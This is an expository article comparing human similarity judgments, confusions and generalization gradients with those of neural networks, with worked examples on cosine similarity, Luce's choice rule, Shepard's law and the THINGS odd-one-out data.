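# Do Models Generalize Along the Lines of Human Similarity Judgments?

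## What similarity, generalization and confusion are, and how they are measured

Similarity, in psychology, is the degree to which a person treats two things as alike. People generalize what they learn about one thing to similar things, as when a child stung by a wasp also avoids hoverflies. They also confuse similar things, so an adult who glimpses a cat across a dark street might report a small dog. Psychologists have measured both generalization and confusion for decades. Researchers now apply the same measurements to artificial neural networks, programs that learn from examples to recognize images or produce text, to find out whether networks and people treat the same things as alike.

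Accuracy alone cannot settle that. *Directional Confusions Reveal Divergent Inductive Biases Through Rate-Distortion Geometry* (Caglar, Mediano and Lin, 2026) compared people's and networks' answers to photographs from 16 everyday categories, degraded in 12 ways, including added noise, filtering and rotation. Averaged over all conditions, three older image-recognition networks (GoogLeNet, ResNet-152 and VGG-19) did not differ significantly from people in accuracy, but they made different mistakes. Under random noise, ResNet-152's wrong answers were concentrated on "dog" and "keyboard", while people's wrong answers to the same pictures were spread much more evenly across the categories.

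Scores that are "not significantly different on average" are only loosely equal. An older experiment, *Comparing deep neural networks against humans* (Geirhos, Janssen and colleagues, 2017), matched scores more closely. It adjusted the noise until people and three networks got about the same share of pictures right, roughly 46% in one condition and 17% in another. A noise width of 0.06 to 0.10 brought the networks down to 46%, against 0.35 for people, so the two groups no longer saw equally noisy pictures. Their errors still differed, and substantially so as the task got harder. Caglar and colleagues also found different errors when people and networks saw the same pictures.

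When a network makes an error or extends what it has learned to something new, does it follow the similarities that people see? Two systems can make the same number of errors but on different inputs, so *Beyond accuracy* (Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann, 2020) uses a statistic called error consistency to measure whether they err on the same ones. It also cautions that matching errors are necessary for a shared strategy but do not prove one, because different processes can produce the same output, as when the sorting algorithms Quicksort and Mergesort return identical lists by different steps.

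### The basic terms

A similarity judgment is a person's report of how alike things are, given as a rating, a choice or an arrangement. Generalization means applying what was learned about one item to another item. In machine learning, the word often has a narrower meaning, a model's accuracy on new examples. In psychology, it also covers which new items the learning extends to and how its strength falls with distance from the learned item, a curve called the generalization gradient.

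A confusion occurs when an item of one category gets the label of another. It differs from generalization, because a person can extend a fact from robins to sparrows and still tell the two birds apart. Researchers record confusions in a confusion matrix, a table of how often each true category received each label. In a 2017 experiment by Geirhos and colleagues, people who saw an undistorted colour photograph of a cat for a fifth of a second answered "cat" 77.5% of the time and "dog" 11.7% of the time. People typically mixed up bears, cats and dogs, while the networks more often mixed up cars and trucks, a different but still understandable confusion.

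A network turns each input into an embedding, a list of numbers that can be treated as a point in a space. Anyone with access to the network can read these numbers directly. Psychologists can't do this with a person, so they use people's behaviour to infer a psychological space, in which things people treat as similar lie close together. Much of the research on this question compares the two kinds of space.

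Out-of-distribution data differ systematically from the data a model was trained on. For a network trained on ordinary photographs, Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann used black silhouettes, line drawings, and pictures that combine the shape of one object with the surface texture of another. Fine-tuning means training an already trained network further on new examples. In *Can the early human visual system compete with Deep Neural Networks?* (2017), networks trained without distorted pictures tended, at high distortion, to assign every picture to a single class. A network fine-tuned on distorted pictures had a confusion matrix closer to people's. But those distortions were no longer out-of-distribution for it, so the result does not show how the network would handle a kind of distortion it had not been trained on. Some researchers fine-tune a network on similarity judgments, adjusting its embeddings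 to fit them. The result is called a human-aligned model.

### Collecting judgments, and computing their counterparts for a model

The most direct way to measure similarity is to ask people to rate how alike two items are, for every possible pair (190 pairs for 20 items). The average ratings go into a similarity table with one row and one column per item. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (Ku, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual next step, multidimensional scaling, which places the items on a map whose distances fit the table. Applied to ratings of colours, it produces a colour wheel.

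A language model can answer the same question in a prompt. Ku and colleagues report that GPT-3's similarity ratings for pairs of musical tones fell as the interval between the tones widened and rose again at the octave, just as human ratings do. This result is hard to interpret because a model trained largely on text may have learned the pattern from what people write about octaves. Researchers can instead calculate similarity from the model's embeddings.

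The usual calculation is cosine similarity. Multiply the two lists of numbers entry by entry, add up the products, and divide by the product of the two lists' lengths, where the length of a list is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. The result is 1 for points in the same direction from the origin, 0 for points at right angles and −1 for opposite ones. Suppose a tiny network gives these embeddings:

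- cat: (3, 4, 0)
- dog: (4, 3, 0)
- car: (0, 3, 4)

Each vector has length 5, so we divide each dot product by 25. The cosine similarity is (12 + 12 + 0) / 25 = 0.96 for cat and dog, 12 / 25 = 0.48 for cat and car, and 9 / 25 = 0.36 for dog and car. Doubling every number in the car's vector would not change these results, because cosine similarity depends only on the vectors' directions. It is also the same in either order (cat to car equals car to cat) and does not depend on which other items are present. Human similarity judgments may depend on both order and the other items. Amos Tversky's 1977 contrast model, which compares lists of features, was partly a response to evidence that the order of comparison matters.

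People use rating scales differently, so one person's 7 may be another's 5. The odd-one-out task avoids this problem by showing three items, such as a cat, a dog and a car, and asking which is least like the other two. For a model, researchers find the pair with the highest cosine similarity and take the remaining item as the answer. If the cat and dog are the closest pair, the answer is the car. Random answers would match a person's a third of the time. The third item also affects how the other two are compared, because it suggests which features matter. A cat and a dog clearly form a pair next to a car, but less clearly next to a lion.

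*Obtaining psychological embeddings through joint kernel and metric learning* uses a related task, in which people see a query item and select the most similar of up to eight others. Its model sets the probability of selecting an item equal to that item's similarity to the query, divided by the sum of all the options' similarities to the query. If the query is cat, the options are dog and car, and the cosines above stand in for similarity, people would choose dog with probability 0.96 / (0.96 + 0.48), or two thirds. Given people's actual choices, a researcher can use the same formula to look for the positions in psychological space that make those choices most likely.

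In an arrangement task, people move pictures around a screen or table, placing them closer together the more alike they seem. One arrangement gives the distances between all pairs at once, which takes far less work than rating each pair. But some sets of judgments can't be represented accurately in two dimensions. For example, at most three items can all be equally far from one another on a flat surface. The equivalent measure for a model is the set of distances between its embeddings, either in their original space or after reducing them to two dimensions.

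Confusions can only be measured if there are errors, so the experimenter has to make the task hard. In the 2017 study, each image appeared for 200 milliseconds, followed by a burst of visual noise, and the person then had 1.5 seconds to click on one of 16 icons. A network is given the same images, and its highest-scoring category counts as its answer. Networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, classify images into 1,000 fine-grained classes that include many breeds of dog. Geirhos and colleagues averaged the probabilities of all the breeds to get a value for "dog". Summing them would have favoured categories with more subclasses, so a network's confusion matrix depends slightly on how these probabilities are combined.

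Similarity tables can also be built from other behaviour. *Auditory perceptual maps in humans and mice share common structures* built one table from people's ratings of pairs among 20 pulsed sounds, and another from a task in which people learned to respond to some sounds and not others. In the second table, the similarity of two sounds was one minus the difference in how often people responded to each. If they responded to one sound 80% of the time and to another 70% of the time, the similarity was 0.9. Mice cannot rate sounds, but the rate at which they poke their noses in response to each sound gives a table of the same form.

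### How good could a model's score be?

The noise ceiling is the best score a model could reach, given that people disagree with each other. Suppose that on one odd-one-out trial 70% of people choose the car, 20% the dog and 10% the cat. A model that gives one answer per trial can match at most 70% of these responses. If the most popular answer on a second trial attracts only 50%, the ceiling over both trials is 60%. A model that scores 54% is better than its raw score suggests, because it is more than three quarters of the way from chance (33%) to the ceiling.

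Researchers estimate the ceiling in different ways. Two people chosen at random would agree on the first trial only 54% of the time (0.7² + 0.2² + 0.1²), so a ceiling based on agreement between individuals is lower than one based on the majority answer, and a good model can exceed the lower ceiling. For ratings, a common estimate correlates each person's table with the average of everyone else's. A reported "percentage of the noise ceiling" is hard to interpret unless you know which estimate was used as the denominator.

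### Comparing two whole tables

Rank correlation measures how well a person's similarity table agrees with a model's. It compares only the order of the pairs, from most to least similar, because a rating of 8 out of 10 has no natural equivalent as a cosine. Adding a truck with embedding (2, 3, 6) to the example gives four items and six pairs. The ratings are invented.

| Pair | Person's rating | Rank | Model's cosine | Rank | Squared rank difference |
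|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| car, truck | 9 | 1 | 0.94 | 2 | 1 |
| cat, dog | 8 | 2 | 0.96 | 1 | 1 |
| dog, truck | 4 | 3 | 0.49 | 4 | 1 |
| dog, car | 3 | 4 | 0.36 | 6 | 4 |
| cat, car | 2 | 5 | 0.48 | 5 | 0 |
| cat, truck | 1 | 6 | 0.51 | 3 | 9 |

Spearman's rank correlation is 1 − 6S/(n(n² − 1)), where S is the sum of the squared differences in rank and n is the number of pairs. Here S is 16 and n is 6, so the correlation is 1 − 96/210, or about 0.54. A value of 1 would mean the two rankings are identical, and a value near 0 would mean they are unrelated.

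The correlation of 0.54 comes entirely from both tables grouping the two animals together and the two vehicles together. Among the four pairs of an animal and a vehicle, the correlation is −0.40. A model can therefore get a respectable score by separating a few broad groups, even if it gets the finer order wrong. This is easy with real image collections, because they contain broad groups such as animals, vehicles and tools. The pairs also aren't independent, since each item appears in several of them, so a standard significance test will overstate the correlation's significance.

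*Scalable and Interpretable Representation Alignment with Ordinal Similarity* (Soares, Gawade and colleagues, 2026) proposes a score that is easier to interpret. Each comparison takes one item as the anchor and records which of two other items is closer to it. The score is the share of all such comparisons that have the same result in both spaces. Unrelated spaces score about 0.5 when ties are rare. In the example, 9 of the 12 comparisons agree, so the score is 0.75.

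Using only the order of the distances also limits the effect of outliers. One outlying embedding among 100 items enters only 3% of the three-item comparisons, and by a bound that Soares and colleagues prove, it can change the score by at most 0.03, however extreme it is. Discarding the distances loses little information when there are many items, because the orderings determine the layout almost completely, apart from its overall size and orientation. The general practice of comparing spaces through their similarity tables comes from neuroscience, where it is called representational similarity analysis.

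### From similarity to confusion

Ratings and confusions are different kinds of data, and a formula from the 1950s and 1960s connects them. Roger Shepard put forward the original version in 1957 and R. Duncan Luce a general one in 1963. The similarity-choice rule holds that the chance of answering j to item i is proportional to the response bias for j times the similarity of i and j:

P(j | i) = b(j) × s(i, j) / [sum over all categories k of b(k) × s(i, k)]

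The response bias b(j) is the tendency to give answer j regardless of the item. Nosofsky (1985), in *Luce's choice model and Thurstone's categorical judgment model compared*, lists the constraints: the biases sum to 1, each item's similarity to itself is 1, and s(i, j) equals s(j, i).

Suppose again that there are three categories, where cat and dog have similarity 0.5 and each has similarity 0.1 to car. The bias is 0.5 for "dog" and 0.25 for both "cat" and "car". For a picture of a cat, the three products are 0.25 × 1 = 0.25 for "cat", 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 for "dog" and 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.025 for "car". Dividing each product by their sum, 0.525, gives the first row below. The other rows are calculated the same way.

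| Picture shown | Answer "cat" | Answer "dog" | Answer "car" |
|---|---|---|---|
| cat | 48% | 48% | 5% |
| dog | 19% | 77% | 4% |
| car | 8% | 15% | 77% |

Cats are mistaken for dogs 48% of the time and dogs for cats only 19%, although the similarity is 0.5 in both directions. So asymmetric confusion rates are not by themselves evidence of asymmetric similarity. Under the rule, the bias cancels out when the product of the two confusion rates is divided by the product of the two rates of correct answers. The square root of that ratio is the similarity, which is 0.5 for cat and dog.

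The rule may also explain the ResNet-152 case. As noise increases, all inputs come to look alike to the network, every similarity approaches 1, and the formula reduces to P(j | i) = b(j). The answers then reflect bias and carry almost no information about similarity. So a network that outputs "dog" for nearly any noisy picture may not treat keyboards as similar to dogs. The bias would have to be unusual, though, because Geirhos and colleagues found that the favoured categories varied with both the network and the type of distortion.

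The rule does not always hold for people. It implies that, for any three categories, multiplying the chances of confusion around the loop gives the same product in either direction. For example, the chance of cat → dog times dog → car times car → cat must equal the chance of cat → car times car → dog times dog → cat (both products are about 0.0014 in the table). *On the Validity of Luce's Similarity Choice Model for Confusion Data* (De Soete, 1984) tested the rule's assumptions on ten published confusion matrices and found systematic violations of this equality. So no set of response biases can explain all of the directional structure in human errors.

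Other apparent failures of the rule have had different causes, such as the curve assumed in fitting it. Shepard treated similarity as falling with distance in psychological space, and fitting the rule to data requires assuming a curve for that fall (the shape of the curve is the subject of Shepard's law of generalization). An earlier study, in which two people identified eight sounds by loudness, had counted strongly against the rule. Nosofsky refitted the data with a different curve, and the rule then did slightly better than its main rival in three of four cases.

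### Is similarity anything at all?

The philosopher Nelson Goodman thought similarity was a nearly useless notion. In "Seven Strictures on Similarity" (1972), he argued that calling two things similar conveys nothing until we specify in what respect. A zebra is more like a horse than like a barber's pole, unless we give stripes enough weight. Counting only the important properties does not help, since which properties are important depends on context and interest.

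Satosi Watanabe had given the worry a mathematical form in 1969, which he called the ugly duckling theorem. A duckling and two swans can form eight groups, counting the empty one. Suppose the similarity of two birds is the number of groups that contain both. The duckling and the first swan share two groups, the one with just those two and the one with all three birds. The two swans also share two, so by this measure the duckling is as similar to a swan as the swans are to each other. In general, n objects form 2ⁿ groups, and any two objects share a quarter of them, because each of the other n − 2 objects can be either in or out of a group that contains both.

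The theorem is correct, but it depends on counting every group equally, including ones nobody has a use for, such as "the duckling and the second swan", and people do not count that way. The empirical reply to Goodman is that researchers do not need to specify in advance the respects in which things are similar, because people's judgments show which properties they weigh and how heavily. Ku and colleagues call similarity "ambiguous by design", meaning that the researcher leaves the question open.

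I think this reply works, up to a point → 

The reply concedes something to Goodman, because the weights belong to particular people doing a particular task with particular items, and they may shift when any of these changes. Similarity still does more than summarize one experiment, since it sometimes predicts behaviour in another. In the study of pulsed sounds, the perceptual maps predicted decisions in the discrimination task, where nobody had asked how alike the sounds were. Watanabe's theorem also applies to networks. A network that classifies anything must weigh some properties above others, and its training determines which, but these may not be the ones people use.

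## Shepard's law of generalization, tested on the distances inside vision models

In 1987 Roger Shepard proposed a law for how generalization weakens with distance. Earlier psychologists had measured distance physically, for example as a difference in wavelength, and had found no common curve. Shepard measured it in psychological space instead. He claimed that as this distance grows, the chance that someone extends a property from one item to another falls steeply at first and then more and more gently, usually close to exponentially. He found such curves for shapes, speech sounds, Morse code signals and colours (in pigeons as well as people), and he meant the law to hold for any intelligent creature. Psychologists call this shape "concave upward", or just "concave", though mathematicians would call it convex.

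### Deriving the curve

Shepard and Kannappan summarize a derivation of the law in *Connectionist Implementation of a Theory of Generalization*. Suppose mushrooms differ only in how dark their caps are, so that each is a point on a line. Someone eats one and falls ill. The poisonous kind presumably covers some stretch of the line that includes this mushroom, but the person does not know how long the stretch is or where it starts. The problem is to find the probability that a second mushroom, at distance d from the first, lies in the same stretch.

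If the stretch has a known length s, its possible positions are those that cover the first mushroom, and all of them are equally likely. The share that also covers the second mushroom, a distance d away, is 1 − d/s, or zero if d is greater than s. With s = 4 and d = 1, the share is three quarters. The generalization gradient for a known length is therefore a straight line that reaches zero at distance s.

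Since the size is unknown, the person has to average these lines over all possible sizes:

g(d) = ∫ p(s) × (1 − d/s) ds, for s from d to infinity

Here p(s) is the probability density of size s among regions that cover the first item. Suppose p(s) = m²·s·exp(−m·s), where a larger m means smaller regions (the average length is 2/m). The s in the density cancels the s under d, which leaves the integral of m²·(s − d)·exp(−m·s). Substituting u for s − d turns this into exp(−m·d) times the integral of m²·u·exp(−m·u) from zero to infinity. That integral is 1 because it is the density p summed over all sizes, so g(d) is exactly exp(−m·d).

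With m = 0.5, the average region is 4 units long:

| Distance d | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Size known to be 4 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 |
| Size unknown, average 4 | 0.61 | 0.37 | 0.14 | 0.02 |

There is an argument for this density. Someone who knows only the average size of regions, and wants to assume as little else as possible, should give sizes the density m·exp(−m·s). This is the maximum-entropy choice, which Shepard and Kannappan call the most reasonable one in the absence of other information. A region's chance of covering a particular mushroom is proportional to its length, so the density gains a factor of s among the regions that cover it. Rescaling it to sum to 1 gives the formula above.

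Other densities produce other curves, but all of them are convex, because the second derivative of g is p(d)/d, which is never negative. Finding a convex curve in data therefore does little to show which version of the theory is right. The exponential is a much more specific prediction.

Joshua Tenenbaum and Thomas Griffiths extended the theory in 2001 to several examples at once. Their main addition was the size principle: if the examples are random draws from the region, a small region makes each of them more probable than a large one does. For instance, two candidate regions might start out equally likely, with one of length 10 inside another of length 40. One example from inside the small region has likelihood 1/10 under the small region and 1/40 under the large one, so the small region now has probability 0.8. After three such examples, the odds are 64 to 1 in favor of the small region.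 The chance of generalizing to an item that only the large region covers is therefore 20% after one example and 1.5% after three. In Shepard's version, where the examples just happen to fall in the region, it would stay at 50%.

They also dropped the requirement that regions be stretches of a line. If 60, 30 and 50 are the hormone levels of healthy patients, 47 seems more likely than 80 to be another healthy level. If a teacher gives the same numbers as examples of a mathematical concept, 80 seems more likely to be another example, since it is also a multiple of ten. In 2003, Nick Chater and Paul Vitányi published a version that does without a space altogether. They defined the distance between two items as the length of the shortest computer program that turns one into the other. A photograph and its negative differ at nearly every pixel but are close by this measure, because a very short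 program can swap light and dark. Chater and Vitányi proved a form of the law for this distance, but this form is hard to test because no general procedure can find the shortest program.

### People's judgments of photographs

For decades the evidence for the law came from small sets of simple items, partly because the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of items. *The Universal Law of Generalization Holds for Naturalistic Stimuli* (Marjieh, Jacoby and colleagues, 2023) tested it on 120 photographs each of animals, fruits and vegetables. The 214,200 similarity ratings, ten for each pair of pictures within a category, came from *Evaluating (and Improving) the Correspondence Between Deep Neural Networks and Human Representations* (Peterson, Abbott and Griffiths, 2018).

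Marjieh and colleagues then measured generalization itself. They told 2,406 people in the United States that the animal (or fruit, or vegetable) in one picture had "enzyme X132" and asked them to rate, from 0 to 10, how likely the one in a second picture was to have it too. The enzyme is fictitious, so nobody could know or look up the answer. The researchers converted the 390,819 judgments into similarities by combining the ratings for the two directions of each pair into a single number, which removes any effect of which picture came first.

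The researchers then used multidimensional scaling to place each set of pictures in a four-dimensional space, and fitted several curves to the relation between distance and judgment. The table gives R², the share of the variation among pairs that each curve accounts for.

| Pictures | Similarity, exponential | Similarity, straight line | Enzyme, exponential | Enzyme, straight line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
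| Animals | 0.85 | 0.78 | 0.52 | 0.50 |
| Fruits | 0.58 | 0.44 | 0.32 | 0.30 |
| Vegetables | 0.65 | 0.51 | 0.20 | 0.18 |

The exponential fitted better every time. A far more flexible curve, built from 20 spline functions, improved on its fit by at most 0.007. A quadratic, which could have curved either way, curved upward in all six cases and fitted about as well as the exponential.

The evidence is good for similarity ratings. For generalization, which is what the law describes, the exponential fits only about two percentage points better than a straight line. A statistic that penalizes extra parameters still clearly favours the exponential, but that statistic assumes the pairs are independent, and they aren't.

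The enzyme judgments were also noisy. When Marjieh and colleagues split the judgments of vegetables into random halves, the halves correlated at only 0.19, against 0.58 for animals. Noise may explain part of the gap between the two tasks, whose results correlated at 0.71 for animals, 0.55 for fruits and 0.36 for vegetables. Applying the standard correction for noise to the published figures raises these correlations to roughly 0.86, 0.83 and 0.72. So similarity and generalization are closely related in people, but probably not identical.

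The method is also somewhat circular. Multidimensional scaling fits the distances to the judgments, so the curve is almost certain to fall with distance, and only its shape is a finding. Distances from a neural network avoid this problem because they don't depend on the judgments.

### Predicting the ratings from network features

Peterson and colleagues had collected their ratings to test networks. More than 1,200 people gave 428,400 ratings on six sets of 120 photographs (animals, automobiles, fruits, furniture, vegetables and a mixed set called "various"). The researchers ran the photographs through four image classifiers and used the numbers in the last layer before the classification as each picture's features. They predicted the similarity of two pictures from the inner product of their features, which is the numerator of cosine similarity. VGG predicted the ratings best in every set.

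They then gave each feature its own weight. In the earlier example, the embeddings were (3, 4, 0) for the cat, (4, 3, 0) for the dog and (0, 3, 4) for the car. Their inner products are 24 for cat and dog, 12 for cat and car, and 9 for dog and car. The car shares only the second feature with the animals. Setting that feature's weight to zero reduces the inner product to 12 for cat and dog, and to 0 for both pairs with the car. The researchers chose the weights by regression, with a penalty on large weights to limit overfitting.

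| Pictures | Consistency of human ratings | Unweighted features | Reweighted, tested on new pictures | Reweighted, tested on new pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Animals | 0.90 | 0.58 | 0.74 | 0.84 |
| Automobiles | 0.83 | 0.51 | 0.58 | 0.79 |
| Fruits | 0.57 | 0.27 | 0.36 | 0.53 |
| Furniture | 0.65 | 0.19 | 0.35 | 0.67 |
| Various | 0.70 | 0.37 | 0.54 | 0.72 |
| Vegetables | 0.62 | 0.27 | 0.35 | 0.52 |

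The last column overstates how well the method works, because both pictures in a test pair could have appeared in other pairs used to fit the regression. When Peterson and colleagues kept the test pictures entirely separate, the score for furniture dropped from 0.67 to 0.35, which is still well above 0.19.

The unweighted features also missed groupings that people make. Human ratings of the animals produce distinct clusters (birds, reptiles, herbivores and so on) and a sensible family tree, but the unweighted features produced neither. When the researchers used those features to sort new animal pictures into three groups, primates ended up with four-legged animals, and small land animals with marine ones. Reweighting the features fixed both problems. The network apparently already contained the information but weighted it wrongly for this task. This is unsurprising, because the network was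 trained to separate 1,000 very different kinds of object, which hardly requires weighting features as people do when they compare animals.

The weights were specific to the category they were learned from. Weights learned from fruits gave an R² of 0.14 on animals, far worse than no weighting. Weights learned from five sets together reportedly did much better on the sixth, with an R² between 0.53 and 0.63. Those figures are hard to reconcile with the table, because the 0.63 for fruits is higher than the score of weights trained on fruits.

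In a second experiment, Peterson and colleagues tested category learning instead of ratings. They divided new pictures into two, three or four categories, using either the original or the reweighted similarities, and 2,880 people learned the categories by trial and error. People learned the categories based on the reweighted similarities more easily. With older, hand-designed image features, the reweighted categories were harder to learn than the original ones, so reweighting doesn't always help. The experiment is some of the better evidence that the reweighted similarities capture how people group things as well as how they use a rating scale.

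### One curve for 24 models

In *Deep Vision Models Follow Shepard's Universal Law of Generalization* (2025), Carstensen, Favila and Frankland tested whether human similarity ratings fall along Shepard's curve as distances inside a network increase. They used the same six sets of ratings and 24 models from eight families. VGG, ResNet and ViT had learned to classify images, and CLIP and OpenCLIP to match images with text. DINO and DINOv2 had learned from images without labels, and DreamSim from human similarity judgments.

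For each pair of pictures, the researchers computed the cosine distance (one minus cosine similarity) between their representations in the model's last hidden layer. They divided the range of distances into 100 equal bins, averaged the human ratings within each bin, and fitted four curves to the averages. A bell-shaped Gaussian fitted best, with an average R² of 0.85, followed by the quadratic (0.84), the exponential (0.82) and the straight line (0.68). The curves fitted better than the straight line in every model family. Over 83% of the quadratics bent upward.

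The models' distances also accounted for 87% of the variation in the distances that multidimensional scaling infers from the ratings. A baseline that compared pixels accounted for 8%, and no curve reliably fit its distances better than a straight line across the six sets. So not every measure of image difference would produce this result. DreamSim did no better than the other models despite its training.

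*Evidence for Shepard's Law in the Representational Spaces of Deep Vision Models* (Carstensen, Frankland and Favila, 2025), a shorter companion paper, raised the number of models to 26 and examined the hidden layers of one of them, VGG11. The curved fits had a clear advantage reliably only in the last four hidden layers. CLIP and OpenCLIP were consistently among the models whose curves came closest to the human one, which suggests that learning from captions helps. But word-embedding distances between the category names alone (such as "tiger") gave a noticeably weaker fit.

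The 0.85 and the 87% both describe averages over bins, and averaging removes most of the scatter. In Marjieh and colleagues' human data, binning likewise raised the R² of the exponential fit for animals from 0.85 to 0.99. So a model can follow the average curve closely and still predict individual pairs poorly.

The shape also depends on the choice of distance. If all embeddings have length 1, cosine distance is half the square of straight-line distance. In the earlier example, the cat is 13 times as far from the car as from the dog by cosine distance, but only 3.6 times as far by straight-line distance. A curve that is exponential in cosine distance is therefore Gaussian in straight-line distance. Carstensen and colleagues repeated the main analysis with straight-line distance and got similar results, which removes much of the worry about the upward bend. The Gaussian's better fit than the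 exponential is harder to interpret, because a Gaussian bends downward near zero, which the simple derivation above rules out. However, Shepard expected noise and delay to turn the exponential into a Gaussian when people learn from several similar items.

Carstensen and colleagues stress an exception for the pairs that people rate as most alike. Two photographs of giraffes, for example, may lie farther apart in a network than their rating would suggest. The researchers found this in every model and every image set. However, they sorted the pairs by human rating before looking at the errors, and any imperfect prediction looks too low for the cases with the highest scores, so some of the effect must come from the sorting. Sorting the pairs by predicted similarity instead would show how much is left.

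### Split and straight gradients in an earlier study

An earlier study of convolutional networks had less clear results. In *Object Detection, Recognition, Deep Learning, and the Universal Law of Generalization*, Rustom, Öğmen and Yazdanbakhsh (2022) trained versions of AlexNet to recognize 15 kinds of animal, using 3,019 pictures, many showing camouflaged animals. They plotted the network's score for a category, such as "bear", against each picture's distance from the centre of the bear pictures in a three-dimensional reduction of the output layer, and used no human ratings.

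The points split into two branches, with the score falling with distance in one and rising in the other. The researchers then searched a grid of points for a different centre from which the score only fell. They found one for each category, and the score fell from it in a roughly straight line, though R² ranged from 0.12 to 0.95 depending on the animal and the method of reducing the space. When a network trained only on clear pictures received camouflaged ones, the camouflaged pictures fell along the same line, mostly near the bottom.

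The search selected the centre because it gave a falling curve, so the curve can't count as evidence. The geometry probably explains the rest. The score for "bear" is one of the 15 coordinates of the output layer. From the middle of the bear pictures, some pictures lie towards higher scores and others towards lower ones, which gives two branches. From a point at the high-scoring edge, moving away mostly lowers that one coordinate, so the result is close to a straight line.

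The straight line may be consistent with an exponential, because Rustom and colleagues analysed the scores before their conversion into probabilities. Classifiers usually do this conversion by exponentiating the scores, so if the other scores stay constant, a score that falls linearly gives odds that fall exponentially.

### Does the model itself generalize this way?

Still, Rustom and colleagues measured a response of the network, which the larger study did not. Carstensen and colleagues plotted human ratings against model distances, and the curve shows how the two are related. It doesn't show that a model which learns something about one picture will extend it to others along the same curve, because the experiment included no such training. The experiment therefore didn't fully test the claim in their paper's title.

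Human ratings could follow Shepard's curve perfectly in a network's embedding space while the network's own generalization followed a straight line, because generalization also depends on how a later step uses the embedding. Suppose we attach a new output to a network, leave everything else fixed, and train the output to give 1 for one picture. If the output is a plain weighted sum of the features and the weights start at zero, ordinary training makes the weights proportional to that picture's embedding. For embeddings of equal length, the response to any other picture is then exactly its cosine similarity to the first, so it falls linearly with cosine distance. After training on the cat, this output would give 0.96 for the dog and 0.48 for the car. If the response instead fell as exp(−3 × distance), the same embeddings would give 0.89 and 0.21.

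The shape of the curve can vary in networks trained on explicit comparisons. In *Bound by semanticity*, Nurisso, Fernando and colleagues (2025) trained a very small network to pick which of several points on a circle was closest to another. The similarity it learned fell roughly linearly with distance, then stayed at zero. They also asked three language models which of two people was born closer to a given year. The models did worse as the year moved further outside the two birth years. A pure exponential would not predict this if the models chose by the similarity-choice rule, because the ratio of the two similarities would stay the same. The result fits an exponential that levels off at a floor of noise. Both experiments measured behaviour, but they tested judgments of closeness, not the extension of a newly learned fact.

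The missing experiment resembles one that Shepard and Kannappan ran on a toy network with 20 inputs in a row. They trained it to respond to the tenth input, then tested all 20, and the response fell exponentially with distance on both sides. But they had built this exponential decay into the connections, so the result showed that a network can implement the theory, not that ordinary training leads to it.

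To test a modern vision model, an experimenter could train a new output on one of the 120 animal photographs, with some unrelated pictures as negative examples so that it doesn't respond positively to every picture, and record its response to the other 119. Repeating this for every photograph would give 14,280 responses, one for each ordered pair. Since the gradient depends partly on how the output is trained, the experimenter would need to try several methods, including training the whole network. A model that accepts both pictures and text could also be asked the enzyme question directly. It would be fair to say that the model follows Shepard's law if the curve bent upward under all of these methods, but an upward bend under only one should be attributed to that method.

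Even then, an exponential curve wouldn't show that the model extends facts to the same things people do. Its generalization could fall off exponentially with distance in a space where a brown bear lies next to a brown sofa. The experimenter would also have to compare the model's responses with people's, pair by pair. The enzyme judgments already provide the human responses, and the animals are the best place to start because people's judgments about them were the most consistent.

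## The odd-one-out test on 1,854 everyday objects

The photographs in those experiments came in sets of 120, and most sets covered a single category. The THINGS database has photographs of 1,854 kinds of object, from aardvark to zucchini. Each kind is concrete, has an English noun for it, and is easy for people to identify when it is the main object in a photograph.

The objects form 1.7 million pairs, too many to rate one by one, so researchers used the odd-one-out task instead. An early release held 1.46 million choices from 5,301 online workers, and the collection later grew to about 4.7 million choices from 12,340 people. More than a billion triplets are possible, so people have judged only about one in 225, but each pair has appeared about eight times on average, usually with a different third object each time.

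That variety is deliberate, because the third object can change which objects people pair. *Revealing interpretable object representations from human behavior* (2019), an early paper on the project, gives an example in which people might pair a tomato with milk if the third object is a table, but perhaps not if it is wine, since milk and wine are both drinks.

Some triplets have an obvious answer (cat, dog, candelabra) and others do not (knife, table, candelabra). To find the noise ceiling, which is the best achievable accuracy, researchers collected 25 answers to each of 1,000 random triplets. *Human Alignment of Neural Network Representations* (Muttenthaler, Dippel and colleagues, 2023) reports a ceiling of 67.22% from these answers, give or take about a point. Guessing gives 33%, so a model that matches people's choices half the time is about halfway from guessing to the ceiling.

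### Learning nameable dimensions from the choices

To turn the choices into a psychological space, researchers give every object a list of random numbers, none of them negative, and adjust the numbers until they predict the choices. The similarity of two objects is the inner product of their lists. The probability that people pair objects a and b, leaving c as the odd one out, is

P(a, b) = exp(s(a, b)) / [exp(s(a, b)) + exp(s(a, c)) + exp(s(b, c))]

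Training raises the probability of the choices people made. A penalty, or an equivalent assumption about which numbers are likely, pushes most numbers towards zero, because a typical object has only a few notable properties. The researchers delete the columns that end up near zero for almost every object. People then name each remaining column after looking at the photographs with the highest values in it.

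The 1.46 million choices yielded 49 dimensions, and the 4.7 million yielded 66. The dimensions listed in *Aligning MLLMs with the Latent Structure of Human Cognition* (2026) include "food-related", "animal-related", "circular or round", "tubular" and "repetitive or spiky". A later version of the method, VICE, produced 68 dimensions from the larger set. The number depends on the amount of data and the method, so it is not a reliable count of the properties in people's minds.

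Four of the dimensions are enough to work through a triplet. The weights here are invented.

| Dimension | Orange | Banana | Basketball |
|---|---|---|---|
| food-related | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| circular or round | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| orange (the colour) | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| sports-related | 0 | 0 | 2 |

The inner products are 2 for orange and banana, 1.5 for orange and basketball, and 0 for banana and basketball. Their exponentials are 7.39, 4.48 and 1, which add up to 12.87. The basketball is therefore the odd one out with probability 57%, the banana with 35% and the orange with 8%.

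Suppose a participant picks the banana because the other two are round. The predicted probability of that answer was 0.35, which is 0.65 below certainty. Training then takes 0.65 times the basketball's weights, subtracts 0.57 times the banana's, multiplies the result by a small step size, and adds it to the orange's weights. The orange's weight for roundness goes up by 0.65 times the step size, and its weight for food goes down by 1.15 times the step size. Its weight for sport also goes up, by 1.30 times the step size, a mistake that other triplets containing the orange will correct.

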